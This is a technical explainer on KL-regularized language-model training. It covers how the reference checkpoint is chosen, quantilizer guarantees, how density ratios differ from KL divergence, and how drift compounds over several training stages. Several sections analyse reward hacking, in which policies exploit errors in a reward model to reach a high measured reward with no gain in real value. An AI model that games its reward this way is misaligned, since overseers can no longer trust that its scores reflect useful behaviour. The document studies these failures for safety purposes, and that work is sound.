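# Choosing the reference checkpoint in KL-regularized training: fine-tuned models, moving anchors and resets

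## Quantilizers, the KL penalty and the training stages of a language model

KL-regularized training uses rewards to improve a language model while keeping it close to an earlier model, called the reference model or anchor. The model being trained, called the policy, generates responses to prompts, and a scoring procedure gives each response a numerical reward. The training objective is the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities for its responses diverge from the reference model's. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

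Engineers have used the KL penalty mainly because, without it, a policy trained to maximize reward can slide into repetitive or nonsensical text. AI safety researchers also care about it because reward scores are imperfect, and a strong optimizer tends to find the places where they are wrong. If people already trust some distribution over actions, an optimizer that can depart from it only to a limited degree can do only limited harm. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved a theorem based on this idea in a 2016 paper on agents called quantilizers. The KL penalty looks like a softer version of the same constraint. Only part of the theorem still applies to the KL penalty, and all of it depends on which model serves as the trusted distribution.

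### The training stages

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution over responses for each prompt. Every stage of training changes this distribution by adjusting the same weights.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across large text corpora. The pretrained model continues a document in the manner of its source, whether that is an encyclopedia or an abusive forum thread. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on example responses, usually requests paired with the kind of answers they want. The result is called the SFT model or instruction-tuned checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights.

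In the next stage, preference training, people or another model compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, usually assuming that response a beats response b with probability exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))), where r is the reward. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's average score under the fitted reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, using a loss function that includes the reference model's probabilities.

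For tasks with checkable answers, developers can replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or a final answer matches the key. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes this as the same reinforcement learning loop with a different source of reward. The order of stages is customary but not required. One run in the lecture applies reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained OLMo 2 model with seven billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning first.

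### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, KL-regularized training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, y is a response sampled from it, r(x, y) is the reward for that response, and E is the average over such responses. The reference model is π_ref. The KL coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and drift, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The divergence itself is an average log ratio,

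KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

again over responses from the policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. To estimate it, a training program samples responses from the policy, computes the probability of each one under both models and averages the difference of the logs.

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is asymmetric, so swapping them changes its value. In the order used here, the penalty is large when the policy often gives responses that the reference rarely gives. Dropping responses adds much less. If a policy drops half of the reference's probability mass and keeps the remaining responses in the same proportions, the divergence is log 2, about 0.7 nats.

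The best possible policy has a closed form:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses and brings the total probability to one. The proof takes one substitution. Solve the formula for r(x, y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_opt.

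The optimal policy is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. If the reference gives a response once in 10,000 tries, and that response earns reward 1 while every other response earns 0, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives it about 2.7 times in 10,000. At β = 0.1, the multiplier before rescaling is about 22,000, and the response makes up 69 percent of the policy's output.

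If two correct answers earn the same reward, their relative probabilities at the optimum are exactly those of the reference, for any positive β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that this can reduce diversity. With a small β and equal verifiable rewards, the optimum tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region. A better optimizer would only reach that optimum faster, because the loss of diversity comes from the objective.

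Developers can also set a target for drift from the reference and adjust β to meet it. According to Lambert, the first work to apply RLHF to language models used a controller that raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2 percent per adjustment. Developers now tend to use a small constant β, and many recipes with verifiable rewards omit the penalty.

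### The Bayesian reading

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. Training is then variational inference, the standard technique of fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior that one cannot compute directly. On this view, the problem is one of inference only because of the penalty. Without it, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, whether or not the score is a good measure.

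The reading is easiest to see with a yes-or-no preference, such as a rule that a dialogue system must never curse. Every response without a curse gets evidence weight 1, and every other response gets 0. The posterior is then the reference model conditioned on not cursing, so responses with curses have probability 0 and the rest keep their relative probabilities. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the general equivalence for whole trajectories of an agent, so the equivalence does not depend on treating the model's work as a single reply.

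This analysis applies to the exact optimum, but a real training run stops short of it. Whether the trained model behaves like a conditioned version of the pretrained distribution is an empirical question that the algebra can't settle. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls the claim that it does the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" and rates it as plausible but uncertain. The alternative is that fine-tuning repurposes the machinery the model uses to predict goal-directed people, producing an agent that itself pursues reward.

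### The quantilizer and its guarantee

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D over actions and a score for each action. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q of D's probability mass and samples from that fraction in the original proportions. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer over the actions possible under D. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives an example in which D weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

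Restricting D to a fraction q of its mass means dividing the surviving probabilities by q. Write Q for the quantilizer's distribution and c for any cost that is never negative. Then:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a,

and so Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The second line means that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. Suppose the base distribution causes a disaster of cost 1 once in 10,000 actions and the other actions cost nothing, so its expected cost is 0.0001. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has an expected cost of at most 0.01. It reaches 0.01 only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1 percent, which is the case a cautious designer should have in mind.

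The bound holds for every non-negative cost c whose expected value under the base distribution is low, so nobody has to specify c or even know it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe this as trusting a class of actions without trusting each action in it. Taylor also proved a converse, which Carey (2019) restates in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. If all one knows about the hidden cost is its expected value under D, no other strategy achieves a better combination of score and worst-case guarantee than the quantilizer. A strategy that ever takes an action to which D gives zero probability has no guarantee, since that action could be arbitrarily costly without changing the expected cost under D.

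Restricting costs to non-negative values assumes that the score can overrate an action but not underrate it. Carey shows that if the hidden part of the value can be unbounded in both directions, only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee. In tests on three simulated tasks (a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game), the quantilizers did better on the true objective than reinforcement learners that maximized the flawed score. The hopping-robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation, but quantilizers on the other two tasks did somewhat worse than imitation.

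A quantilizer's guarantee also weakens with repetition. An agent that quantilizes each of n decisions separately can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by as much as (1/q)^n. With q = 0.5 and a hundred tokens, the factor is 2^100, which is too large for the bound to offer any protection. For a language model, the "action" therefore has to be the whole response, or the whole trajectory when the model works as an agent. The same multiplication can happen when training proceeds in several stages, each with its own limit.

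### A cap on every ratio against a price on the average

The density ratio is how many times more probable an output is under one model than under another. A quantilizer caps this ratio at 1/q for every output. In the Bayesian reading, quantilization means conditioning on the score falling in the top fraction, an event with prior probability q. The KL optimum replaces that sharp cutoff with a smooth weight, which is why people call the KL penalty soft quantilization.

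If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exact optimum is more like a quantilizer, because it also has a cap. No response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. To match a quantilizer with q = 0.01, which has a cap of 100, β must be at least 0.22. At β = 0.1 the cap is about 22,000, and at 0.05 it is about 485 million. Caps this large hardly constrain the model. Learned reward models often have no fixed range, and then this cap doesn't exist.

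The measured divergence is an even poorer guide. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base distribution, and it makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely. Another policy with the same divergence could raise an event with probability 0.0001 under the reference to about 57 percent, while the quantilizer could raise it to at most 1 percent. Two policies with identical KL curves can therefore differ this much in the harm they allow.

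Exceeding the cap adds the least KL divergence when an output is rare under the reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, calculate that raising an output from a tiny reference probability p to a small rate α adds roughly α log(α/p). Going from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore adds about 0.09 nats, even though the density ratio is 10,000. From this they prove that if the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not exponentially rare, then some policies have arbitrarily high measured reward, almost no KL divergence from the base model and no more real value than the base model. This is a failure of usefulness and not necessarily a disaster, but it means that a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a high measured reward reflects real value.

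To see how much this threatens present systems, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. An adversarial search for high-scoring strings found one that, if used 1 percent of the time, would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by 0.03, too small a gain to justify the divergence. They also prove that optimization under a KL penalty increases true value when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. They doubt that the independence holds in practice, and they expect some future rewards to be heavy-tailed. Replacing the KL penalty with conditioning on a score above a threshold would not solve the problem, because with sufficiently heavy-tailed errors the gain in true value still vanishes as the threshold rises.

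One remedy is to penalize the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL regularization is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a reward learned from a fixed dataset. They add a chi-squared penalty, which tracks the average density ratio over the policy's own responses. The output that went from one in a million to one in a hundred adds 100 to that average, but less than a tenth of a nat to the KL divergence. With this penalty, they prove that the policy does well whenever the data cover a good response, and never does much worse than the reference. Capping the average ratio is still weaker than capping the ratio for every output, but it penalizes large increases in probability heavily.

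*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defends KL divergence on this point by comparing it with total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved but not how improbable the destination was. Moving 1 percent of the policy's output to a response incurs the same total variation penalty whether the reference gives that response once in a million tries or practically never. The KL penalty grows as the reference probability falls and is infinite at zero. KL is a reasonable choice among the common penalties, though it lacks the uniform cap that made the quantilizer's proof two lines long.

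Raising β is the obvious response, but it has its own drawback. In experiments on continued training, *ARMOR* (2026) finds that a policy can collapse onto a narrow set of "shortcut" responses with little increase in KL divergence if the reference already contains them. At β = 1, the penalty instead discourages all deviations alike, including good ones. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can follow a flawed reward but doesn't correct the flaw.

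### The reference model and the sampling policy

Reinforcement learning on language models often involves a second kind of closeness, which is easily confused with the first. In proximal policy optimization (PPO) and its relatives, a recent copy of the policy, called the sampling policy, generates a batch of responses. The program then updates the weights several times on that batch, computing for every token the ratio of its new probability to its probability at the time of sampling. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the update favours, moving it further no longer improves the clipped objective for that token.

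Clipping is used because estimates of which tokens helped rely on data from the sampling policy and become unreliable as the trained policy moves away from it. The penalty toward a reference model addresses errors in the reward, which are present even when the batch was just sampled. Each new batch is sampled from the updated policy, so the clipping band moves with it. If a token's probability rose by the permitted 20 percent in each of fifty rounds, it would grow by a factor of about 9,100. A token that started at 0.0001 would end at about 0.91 without ever leaving the band.

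The distinction has become more important. In the recipes for tool-using agents that Lambert surveys, the penalty toward a reference model is disappearing, while engineers put more effort into controlling drift from the sampling policy. That drift is the usual cause of instability in these recipes, because trajectories are long and the software used for generation doesn't match the software used for training. A developer can therefore truthfully report careful regularization even if no term in the objective refers to a model older than the one that generated the last batch.

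### Which distribution the guarantee is about

Theoretical papers often call the anchor the "base model" and sometimes use the term to mean the pretrained model, as Korbak and colleagues and Kwa and colleagues do. In accounts closer to practice, the reference is typically the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, 2026). Lambert's textbook chapter *Regularization* likewise describes it as most often the instruction-tuned model, but adds that it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. These models have different output distributions and produce unwanted behavior at different rates.

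A new policy and a trusted policy can both have a low KL divergence from a base model while the new policy's divergence from the trusted policy is high. Cohen and colleagues show this with a small example. A trusted policy never takes a certain action, a base model trained to imitate it takes the action once in a thousand tries, and the new policy behaves exactly like the base model. The new policy's divergence from the base model is zero and the trusted policy's is about 0.001 nats, but the new policy's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite.

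A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, and the KL penalty measures drift from a reference model. So before asking how tightly a training run constrains its policy, we need to ask which model it keeps the policy close to and whether there was reason to trust that model's behaviour.

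## The supervised fine-tuned model as a fixed reference

Between 2019 and 2023, developers settled on the SFT model as the usual reference for practical reasons, and they normally keep it fixed for the whole run. The penalty therefore does not apply to the first large change to the model, from text predictor to assistant.

### From GPT-2 to the fine-tuned checkpoint

Even the earliest work, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), used a purely pretrained reference for only some of its tasks. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarize texts and to continue passages from books in a chosen style. In each task, the same model was both the starting point and the reference. For summarization, it was the pretrained GPT-2, sampled at a reduced temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. For the book passages, it was GPT-2 after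 further training on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

The team also started the summarization runs from a GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on example summaries. The same kind of human feedback produced quite different summarizers depending on the starting model. Policies that started from the pretrained model copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles, compared with 6 and 30 percent for those that started from the fine-tuned model. Labelers preferred the policy that started from the pretrained model in 80 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 74 percent on news. Its summaries were also more often accurate, since a sentence copied from an article usually stays true.

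In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models with up to 6.7 billion parameters on Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries. They used the resulting checkpoint to generate the initial summaries for labelers to compare, to initialize both the policy and the reward model, and to serve as the reference in the KL penalty.

OpenAI then extended the recipe to general instructions with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The paper's objective penalizes drift from "the SFT model", but the project had two kinds of SFT model. Labelers evaluated models trained for 16 passes over the example responses. The reference was a separate checkpoint trained for only two passes, with 10 percent pretraining data mixed in because that mixture had given the best results in later reinforcement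 learning. Knowing that a lab uses its SFT model as the reference therefore isn't enough to identify the reference distribution.

DPO kept the SFT model as the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used it whenever it was available, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) still describes this as the normal practice.

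### Why developers anchor to it

The main reason for keeping the policy close to this reference is that a reward model's scores are most reliable for responses like those in its training comparisons, which some language model wrote. Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams both wanted the KL penalty to keep the policy's outputs similar to those responses and to preserve variety, so that the policy wouldn't collapse onto a single kind of answer.

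The same reasoning applies to DPO, where the preference pairs are usually samples from an SFT model. A developer who reuses a public dataset may not have the model that generated it. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the preferred responses and use it as the reference. They choose this reference to approximate the source of the data, regardless of whether that source behaves safely.

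Another reason is that pretrained models are poor at answering questions without help. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list the typical failures: the model repeats the question, generates further questions, or adds context instead of answering. If a pretrained model gave a direct, well-formed answer once in a thousand tries, a policy that always gave one would have a KL divergence from it of at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Ziegler's team allowed their style policies 6 or 10 nats in total. With a pretrained reference, the change in answer format alone could use up a KL limit of that size.

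InstructGPT's developers tested the pretrained model as the reference on their smallest policy, which had 1.3 billion parameters. They hoped a stronger penalty would undo the losses that reinforcement learning had caused on standard language benchmarks. Even at β = 2, a hundred times their usual value, the losses remained and the reward fell sharply. They fixed most of the problem by also training on pretraining data during reinforcement learning. The experiment measured capabilities, so it doesn't show how a pretrained reference affects dangerous behavior.

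However, pretrained models give good answers low probability partly because of how they are prompted. Lin and colleagues gave pretrained models a system prompt and as few as three example exchanges. On their test of 1,000 instructions, the prompted models matched or beat the fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat, the latter of which was also trained with RLHF. As an anchor for an assistant, a pretrained model with such a prompt would penalize good answers much less than the same model without one. The experiment used prompting only to generate answers, so it doesn't show how well a prompted model would work in a KL penalty.

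### The first move has no penalty

Supervised fine-tuning also minimizes a KL divergence, but the reference model's place in the formula goes to a dataset. Write D for the distribution of example responses and π for the model in training. As Lambert shows, the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(D ‖ π) = E_D[log D(y|x)] − E_D[log π(y|x)].

The first part doesn't depend on the model. The second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence from the data to the model. This direction is called forward KL because it averages over the target's samples. The penalty in reinforcement learning is reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own samples.

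This formula doesn't include the pretrained model, which supplies the starting weights. A low learning rate and a short run will usually keep the fine-tuned model near the pretrained one, but neither limits how much more likely a particular response can become. InstructGPT's SFT models began to overfit after one pass over the data, based on their loss on held-out examples. The developers trained for 16 passes in total because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving, and they didn't use distance from GPT-3 as a criterion.

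Forward KL also doesn't depend on how the model distributes the rest of its probability, because the loss uses only the probabilities of responses in the dataset. Suppose two models fit the dataset equally well and each has 1 percent of its probability left over. Their losses are identical even if one spreads that 1 percent across millions of harmless variants and the other puts it all on a single harmful response. A penalty toward the pretrained model would differ between the two models if the pretrained model rarely gave the harmful response.

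There is some evidence that fine-tuning can move a model a long way. Lambert describes a visual navigation experiment in which Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with one set of direction words and tested it with another. Supervised fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the changed task from 80.8 percent to 1.3 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8 percent. He also reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) could predict how much a model forgets from its KL divergence from the original, which explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. This divergence is easy to estimate because it is measured on the new task's data.

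The usual KL curve measures divergence from the SFT model, so it starts at zero whether fine-tuning had already moved that model one nat or fifty from the pretrained model. Loose naming makes this earlier shift easier to miss. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B among its "base models", although that model was itself fine-tuned on the output of a larger one.

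### How far fine-tuning moves the model

Lin and colleagues measured the shift token by token. They had a tuned model write an answer, always taking its most likely next token, and checked where each token ranked in the pretrained model's predictions at that position. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7 percent of the tokens were also the pretrained model's top prediction. Two of the three tuned models they tested, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, had been through supervised fine-tuning only. For each of the three tuned models, just 5 to 7 percent of tokens fell outside the pretrained model's top three.

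*Nudging* (2024) found that the pretrained and tuned versions of a model disagree mostly where the pretrained model's predictions are uncertain. This held for Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and the smaller OLMo-7B. It suggests that tuning often selects among continuations that were already plausible.

Fine-tuning shifts some of the most important tokens, so these figures are less reassuring for the safety argument than they may look, even though Lin and colleagues call its effect superficial. Words that open a refusal or a warning, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "However", are among the most frequently shifted. A response that begins with "Sorry" may share most of its vocabulary with one that begins with "Sure" and still have the opposite effect. The shift is also greatest at the start of a response and fades later, partly because the pretrained model is by then continuing from an opening that the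 tuned model wrote and that the pretrained model might never have produced by itself.

Token ranks also don't measure density ratios, which multiply over a response. If 12 tokens in a 200-token answer (6 percent) have shifted, and each has a probability of 0.6 under the tuned model and 0.02 under the pretrained one, then each has a ratio of 30. Even if the other 188 tokens have the same probabilities under both models, the whole answer is 30^12 times likelier under the tuned model, a factor of about 5 × 10^17, or 41 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 allows a factor of at most 100. The probabilities here are invented, but the share of shifted tokens is realistic.

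A large ratio for a harmless answer does no damage in itself, but a bound relative to the pretrained model has to hold for every response, and any cap loose enough to permit this answer would permit almost any other. A low rate of harm in the pretrained model therefore doesn't imply a low rate in the SFT model, so developers have to show separately that the SFT model's rate is low.

### Whether a stronger reference gives a better policy

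If the SFT model is only a convenient choice of reference, another model might work better. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested this in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, using two fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models, one built on Mistral and the other (Tulu 2) on Llama 2. They trained both with DPO on about 64,000 preference pairs and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own and the score is corrected for length.

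In experiments that kept the usual reference and varied β, the best values were smaller than the 0.1 used in earlier projects. The Mistral model did best at 0.01, where its score rose from 7.57 to 16.25, and Tulu 2 did best at 0.02, where its score rose from 8.50 to 10.46. At 0.005, the Mistral model fell back to 12.36 and Tulu 2 produced degenerate text. With a small β, the penalty on whole responses did not prevent extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens. Some became about 22,000 times less likely on average, and the probability of the token that ends a response fell the most, which made answers longer.

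Next they replaced the reference with a stronger model but still trained the same two policies. The table gives the best score across the values of β.

| Policy | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT model | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each policy improved with one of the stronger references but did worse with the other than when it served as its own reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the reference must be compatible with the policy, perhaps through a shared base model or similar pretraining data. This fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing the results, which cover only four combinations of models.

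With a helpful stronger reference, the best β was 1.0, around 50 to 100 times higher than before. At the optimum of DPO, the policy's log odds between two responses equal the reference's log odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. If people prefer one response 95 percent of the time, the reward difference is about 3, so at β = 10 the preference data add only 0.3 nats to the log odds, and the reference supplies the rest. The Mistral policy still reached 18.74 at β = 10, so much of its improvement probably came from imitating the stronger model. Its best score, 20.25, was just below that model's own 20.55. A reference of this kind acts as a teacher, and the penalty pulls the policy toward it and away from where the policy started.

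These experiments are two years old and used small models. Later work has mostly tried other approaches, such as updating the reference during DPO or, in many recipes for reasoning models, removing it. The sensitivity to β still matters wherever a fixed reference remains, because a β chosen for its benchmark score can be very close to a value that causes collapse.

### Rare behavior and the reference's recall

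Developers often distill a large model into a small one by training the small model on the large one's outputs, then run preference training on the result. Distillation tends to keep common behaviors and lose rare ones. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) define a model's recall as the share of behaviors that survives. They argue that a reference with low recall keeps the policy from regaining the lost behaviors, because the policy seldom samples them and the KL penalty opposes their return.

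In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a reward of 1 raised a once-in-10,000 response to 69 percent of the policy's output. If distillation had first reduced that response to one in a billion, the same reward would raise it only to about one in 45,000. A smaller β could in theory offset this, but the policy would almost never sample the response during training, so it would rarely if ever receive the reward.

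When a DPO policy starts as a copy of its reference, their log odds cancel, so the first update has its normal strength even if the reference gives the preferred response a very low probability. Their argument that the training signal vanishes from the start in this case is therefore incorrect. The signal instead fades during training, before the policy has learned to favor the preferred response. Suppose the preferred response starts out e^20 times less likely than the rejected one, and β = 1. Once training has raised the log odds by 3, the signal is below a tenth of its initial strength, and the preferred response is still 24 million times less likely. Liu, Liu and Cohan saw a milder version of this. At β = 0.1, training raised the share of pairs in which their Mistral policy gave the better response the higher probability from 43.5 percent to only 49.5 percent. At β = 0.01, the share reached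 60.5 percent.

Cha and Cho first tested the argument on a toy problem. The true distribution had eight clusters of points in a plane. A high-recall model covered six of them, and a distilled model covered three or four. The reward favored one chosen cluster. Over 20 runs per setting, aligning the six-cluster model and then distilling it gave higher and more consistent rewards than distilling first. The distilled model still did worse when trained for longer.

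They then repeated the comparison with small language models from the SmolLM2 family. The high-recall reference had 360 million parameters and the distilled one had 135 million. With PPO, aligning first was better on every measure. With DPO, aligning first gave higher reward, but distilling first kept slightly more overall recall.

The language-model result is weaker support than it looks. The reference with better recall was also the larger model, and each policy started from its own reference, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recall from that of size or starting point. The reward came from a third model, which Cha and Cho had distilled from the 360-million-parameter model at low temperature, concentrating the third model on common text. The test therefore rewarded typical outputs of one of the two references, so the toy experiment is better evidence for the argument, which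 is about rare, desirable behavior.

Choosing a high-recall reference is sound advice for capability, but the same breadth makes a base distribution hard to trust. The KL penalty keeps rare responses rare, whether they are good or catastrophic, and a quantilizer's guarantee depends on the catastrophic ones staying rare. A pretrained model has the broadest recall, which includes abuse and sabotage. Aligning the model before distilling it also makes distillation the last stage, and distillation, like other supervised training, has no penalty for moving away from the aligned model.

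### Several references at once

A developer who wants the manners of the SFT model and the breadth of the pretrained model could penalize drift from both. With references ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, each with its own coefficient βᵢ, the objective becomes

E[r(x, y)] − Σ βᵢ KL(π ‖ ρᵢ).

Let B be the sum of the coefficients and wᵢ = βᵢ/B the weight of each reference. All the penalties contain the same term in log π, so they combine into a single KL penalty with coefficient B, plus a constant. The optimal policy is

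π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ₁(y|x)^w₁ ρ₂(y|x)^w₂ … exp(r(x, y)/B).

The references combine into a weighted geometric mean, which the reward then tilts as before. A very low probability under either reference can make this mean very low. If one reference gives a response a probability of 0.01 and the other gives it 10^−10, equal weights produce 10^−6 before rescaling, whereas an ordinary average would give about 0.005. If either reference gives it zero, the result is zero.

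When both models give a reply a small but positive probability, the SFT model's lower probability only partly suppresses it, so adding the pretrained model as a second reference can undo some of the effect of fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning has reduced the probability of a harmful reply from one in a thousand to one in 100 million. An equal geometric mixture of the pretrained and SFT models raises it to about three in a million, roughly 300 times the SFT model's rate.

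Rescaling adds to the problem, because the geometric means have to be divided by their sum, C, to make a distribution. C is 1 when the references agree and shrinks as they diverge. For any non-negative cost c, Hölder's inequality gives

E_G[c] ≤ (1/C) (E_ρ₁[c])^w₁ (E_ρ₂[c])^w₂ …,

where G is the rescaled mixture. If the references overlap well, the mixture's expected cost is close to a compromise between theirs. If they don't, the bound can become useless.

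Suppose two cautious models handle a request differently. The first asks a clarifying question 99.9 percent of the time, the second declines 99.9 percent of the time, and both give the same harmful response the remaining 0.1 percent of the time. The geometric mixture of the two always gives the harmful response, because each safe response has probability zero under one of the models. If each model instead gives the other's safe response once in 100 million tries, the harmful response still makes up 83 percent of the mixture. An ordinary average of the two distributions would keep the harmful response at 0.1 percent, but it would also allow anything that either model allows.

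## How divergence adds up over several training stages

Developers often train a model in several stages, and each stage can use the previous stage's policy as its reference. The final policy can then end up far from the first reference, even if every stage stays close to its own. How far it can move depends on the kind of limit each stage imposes. In the formulas below, π₀ is the first reference, πₖ is the policy after stage k, and all quantities are for a single prompt.

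### Caps on the density ratio multiply

For any response y, the density ratio over two stages is the product of the ratios in each:

π₂(y)/π₀(y) = (π₂(y)/π₁(y)) × (π₁(y)/π₀(y)).

If no ratio exceeds 10 in either stage, none can exceed 100 over both. For quantilizers, let Q₁ keep the best-scoring fraction q₁ of a base distribution D, and let Q₂ keep the best-scoring fraction q₂ of Q₁. Each step has its own cap:

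Q₁(a) ≤ D(a)/q₁ and Q₂(a) ≤ Q₁(a)/q₂.

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

Q₂(a) ≤ D(a)/(q₁q₂).

Multiplying both sides by a non-negative cost c(a) and summing over actions gives the two-stage guarantee:

Σ Q₂(a) c(a) ≤ (1/(q₁q₂)) Σ D(a) c(a).

Two 0.1-quantilizers in a row therefore have the same bound as a single 0.01-quantilizer, which is 100 times the expected cost under the first base distribution. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in 10,000 actions, two such stages allow a rate of 1 percent and three allow 10 percent. After four, the bound is 100 percent and offers no protection. A larger q only delays this. With q = 0.5, the bound reaches 82 percent after thirteen stages and exceeds 100 percent after fourteen.

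The proof doesn't use the scores, so the bound holds even if the two stages rank actions by different utilities. With one unchanged utility and no ties, the result is exactly a quantilizer with fraction q₁q₂. To see this, let A₁ be the set of actions that Q₁ keeps, so that D(A₁) = q₁. The second stage keeps a subset A₂ with Q₁(A₂) = q₂. Inside A₁, Q₁ is just D divided by q₁, and so

D(A₂) = q₁ Q₁(A₂) = q₁q₂.

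Every action in A₂ scores higher than the rest of A₁, and every action in A₁ scores higher than every action outside it. A₂ is therefore the top-scoring fraction q₁q₂ of D, and Q₂ samples from it in the same proportions as D. (If actions tie, the one-stage and two-stage procedures may keep different members of the tied group.) With two different utilities, a disastrous action reaches the full bound only if it ranks near the top on both, because the second stage removes it if the second utility ranks it low.

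The same rule applies to best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A response can win only if it is among the N draws, so its probability rises by at most a factor of N. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that best-of-N sampling from a best-of-N distribution is the same as best-of-N² sampling from the original. Its training method uses this fact by repeatedly training a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling from an anchor, with n as small as 2, and then resetting the anchor to that policy. If the imitation is exact in every round, ten rounds with n = 2 are equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 samples from the first model.

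The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* expresses the quantilizer's guarantee in terms of the largest density ratio between an agent's strategy and the base distribution, so a developer who wants to keep the guarantee through several stages would have to track this ratio in each stage and multiply the results. Training programs normally record the KL divergence instead, which doesn't determine the largest ratio.

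### Reward tilts add

A KL-regularized stage that reaches its exact optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the next stage uses the same reward and coefficient but takes π₁ as its reference, then

π₁(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z₁,

π₂(y) = π₁(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z₂ = π₀(y) exp(2r(y)/β) / (Z₁Z₂).

Each further stage adds another r/β to the exponent, so after k stages

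πₖ(y) = π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β) / (Z₁Z₂…Zₖ).

The Z's don't depend on y, so their product only makes the probabilities sum to one. Since k r/β is the same as r/(β/k), this policy is also the optimum of a single stage with reference π₀ and coefficient β/k. For example, ten stages at β = 1 have the same optimum as one stage at β = 0.1, where the KL penalty is ten times weaker. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) both derive this equivalence.

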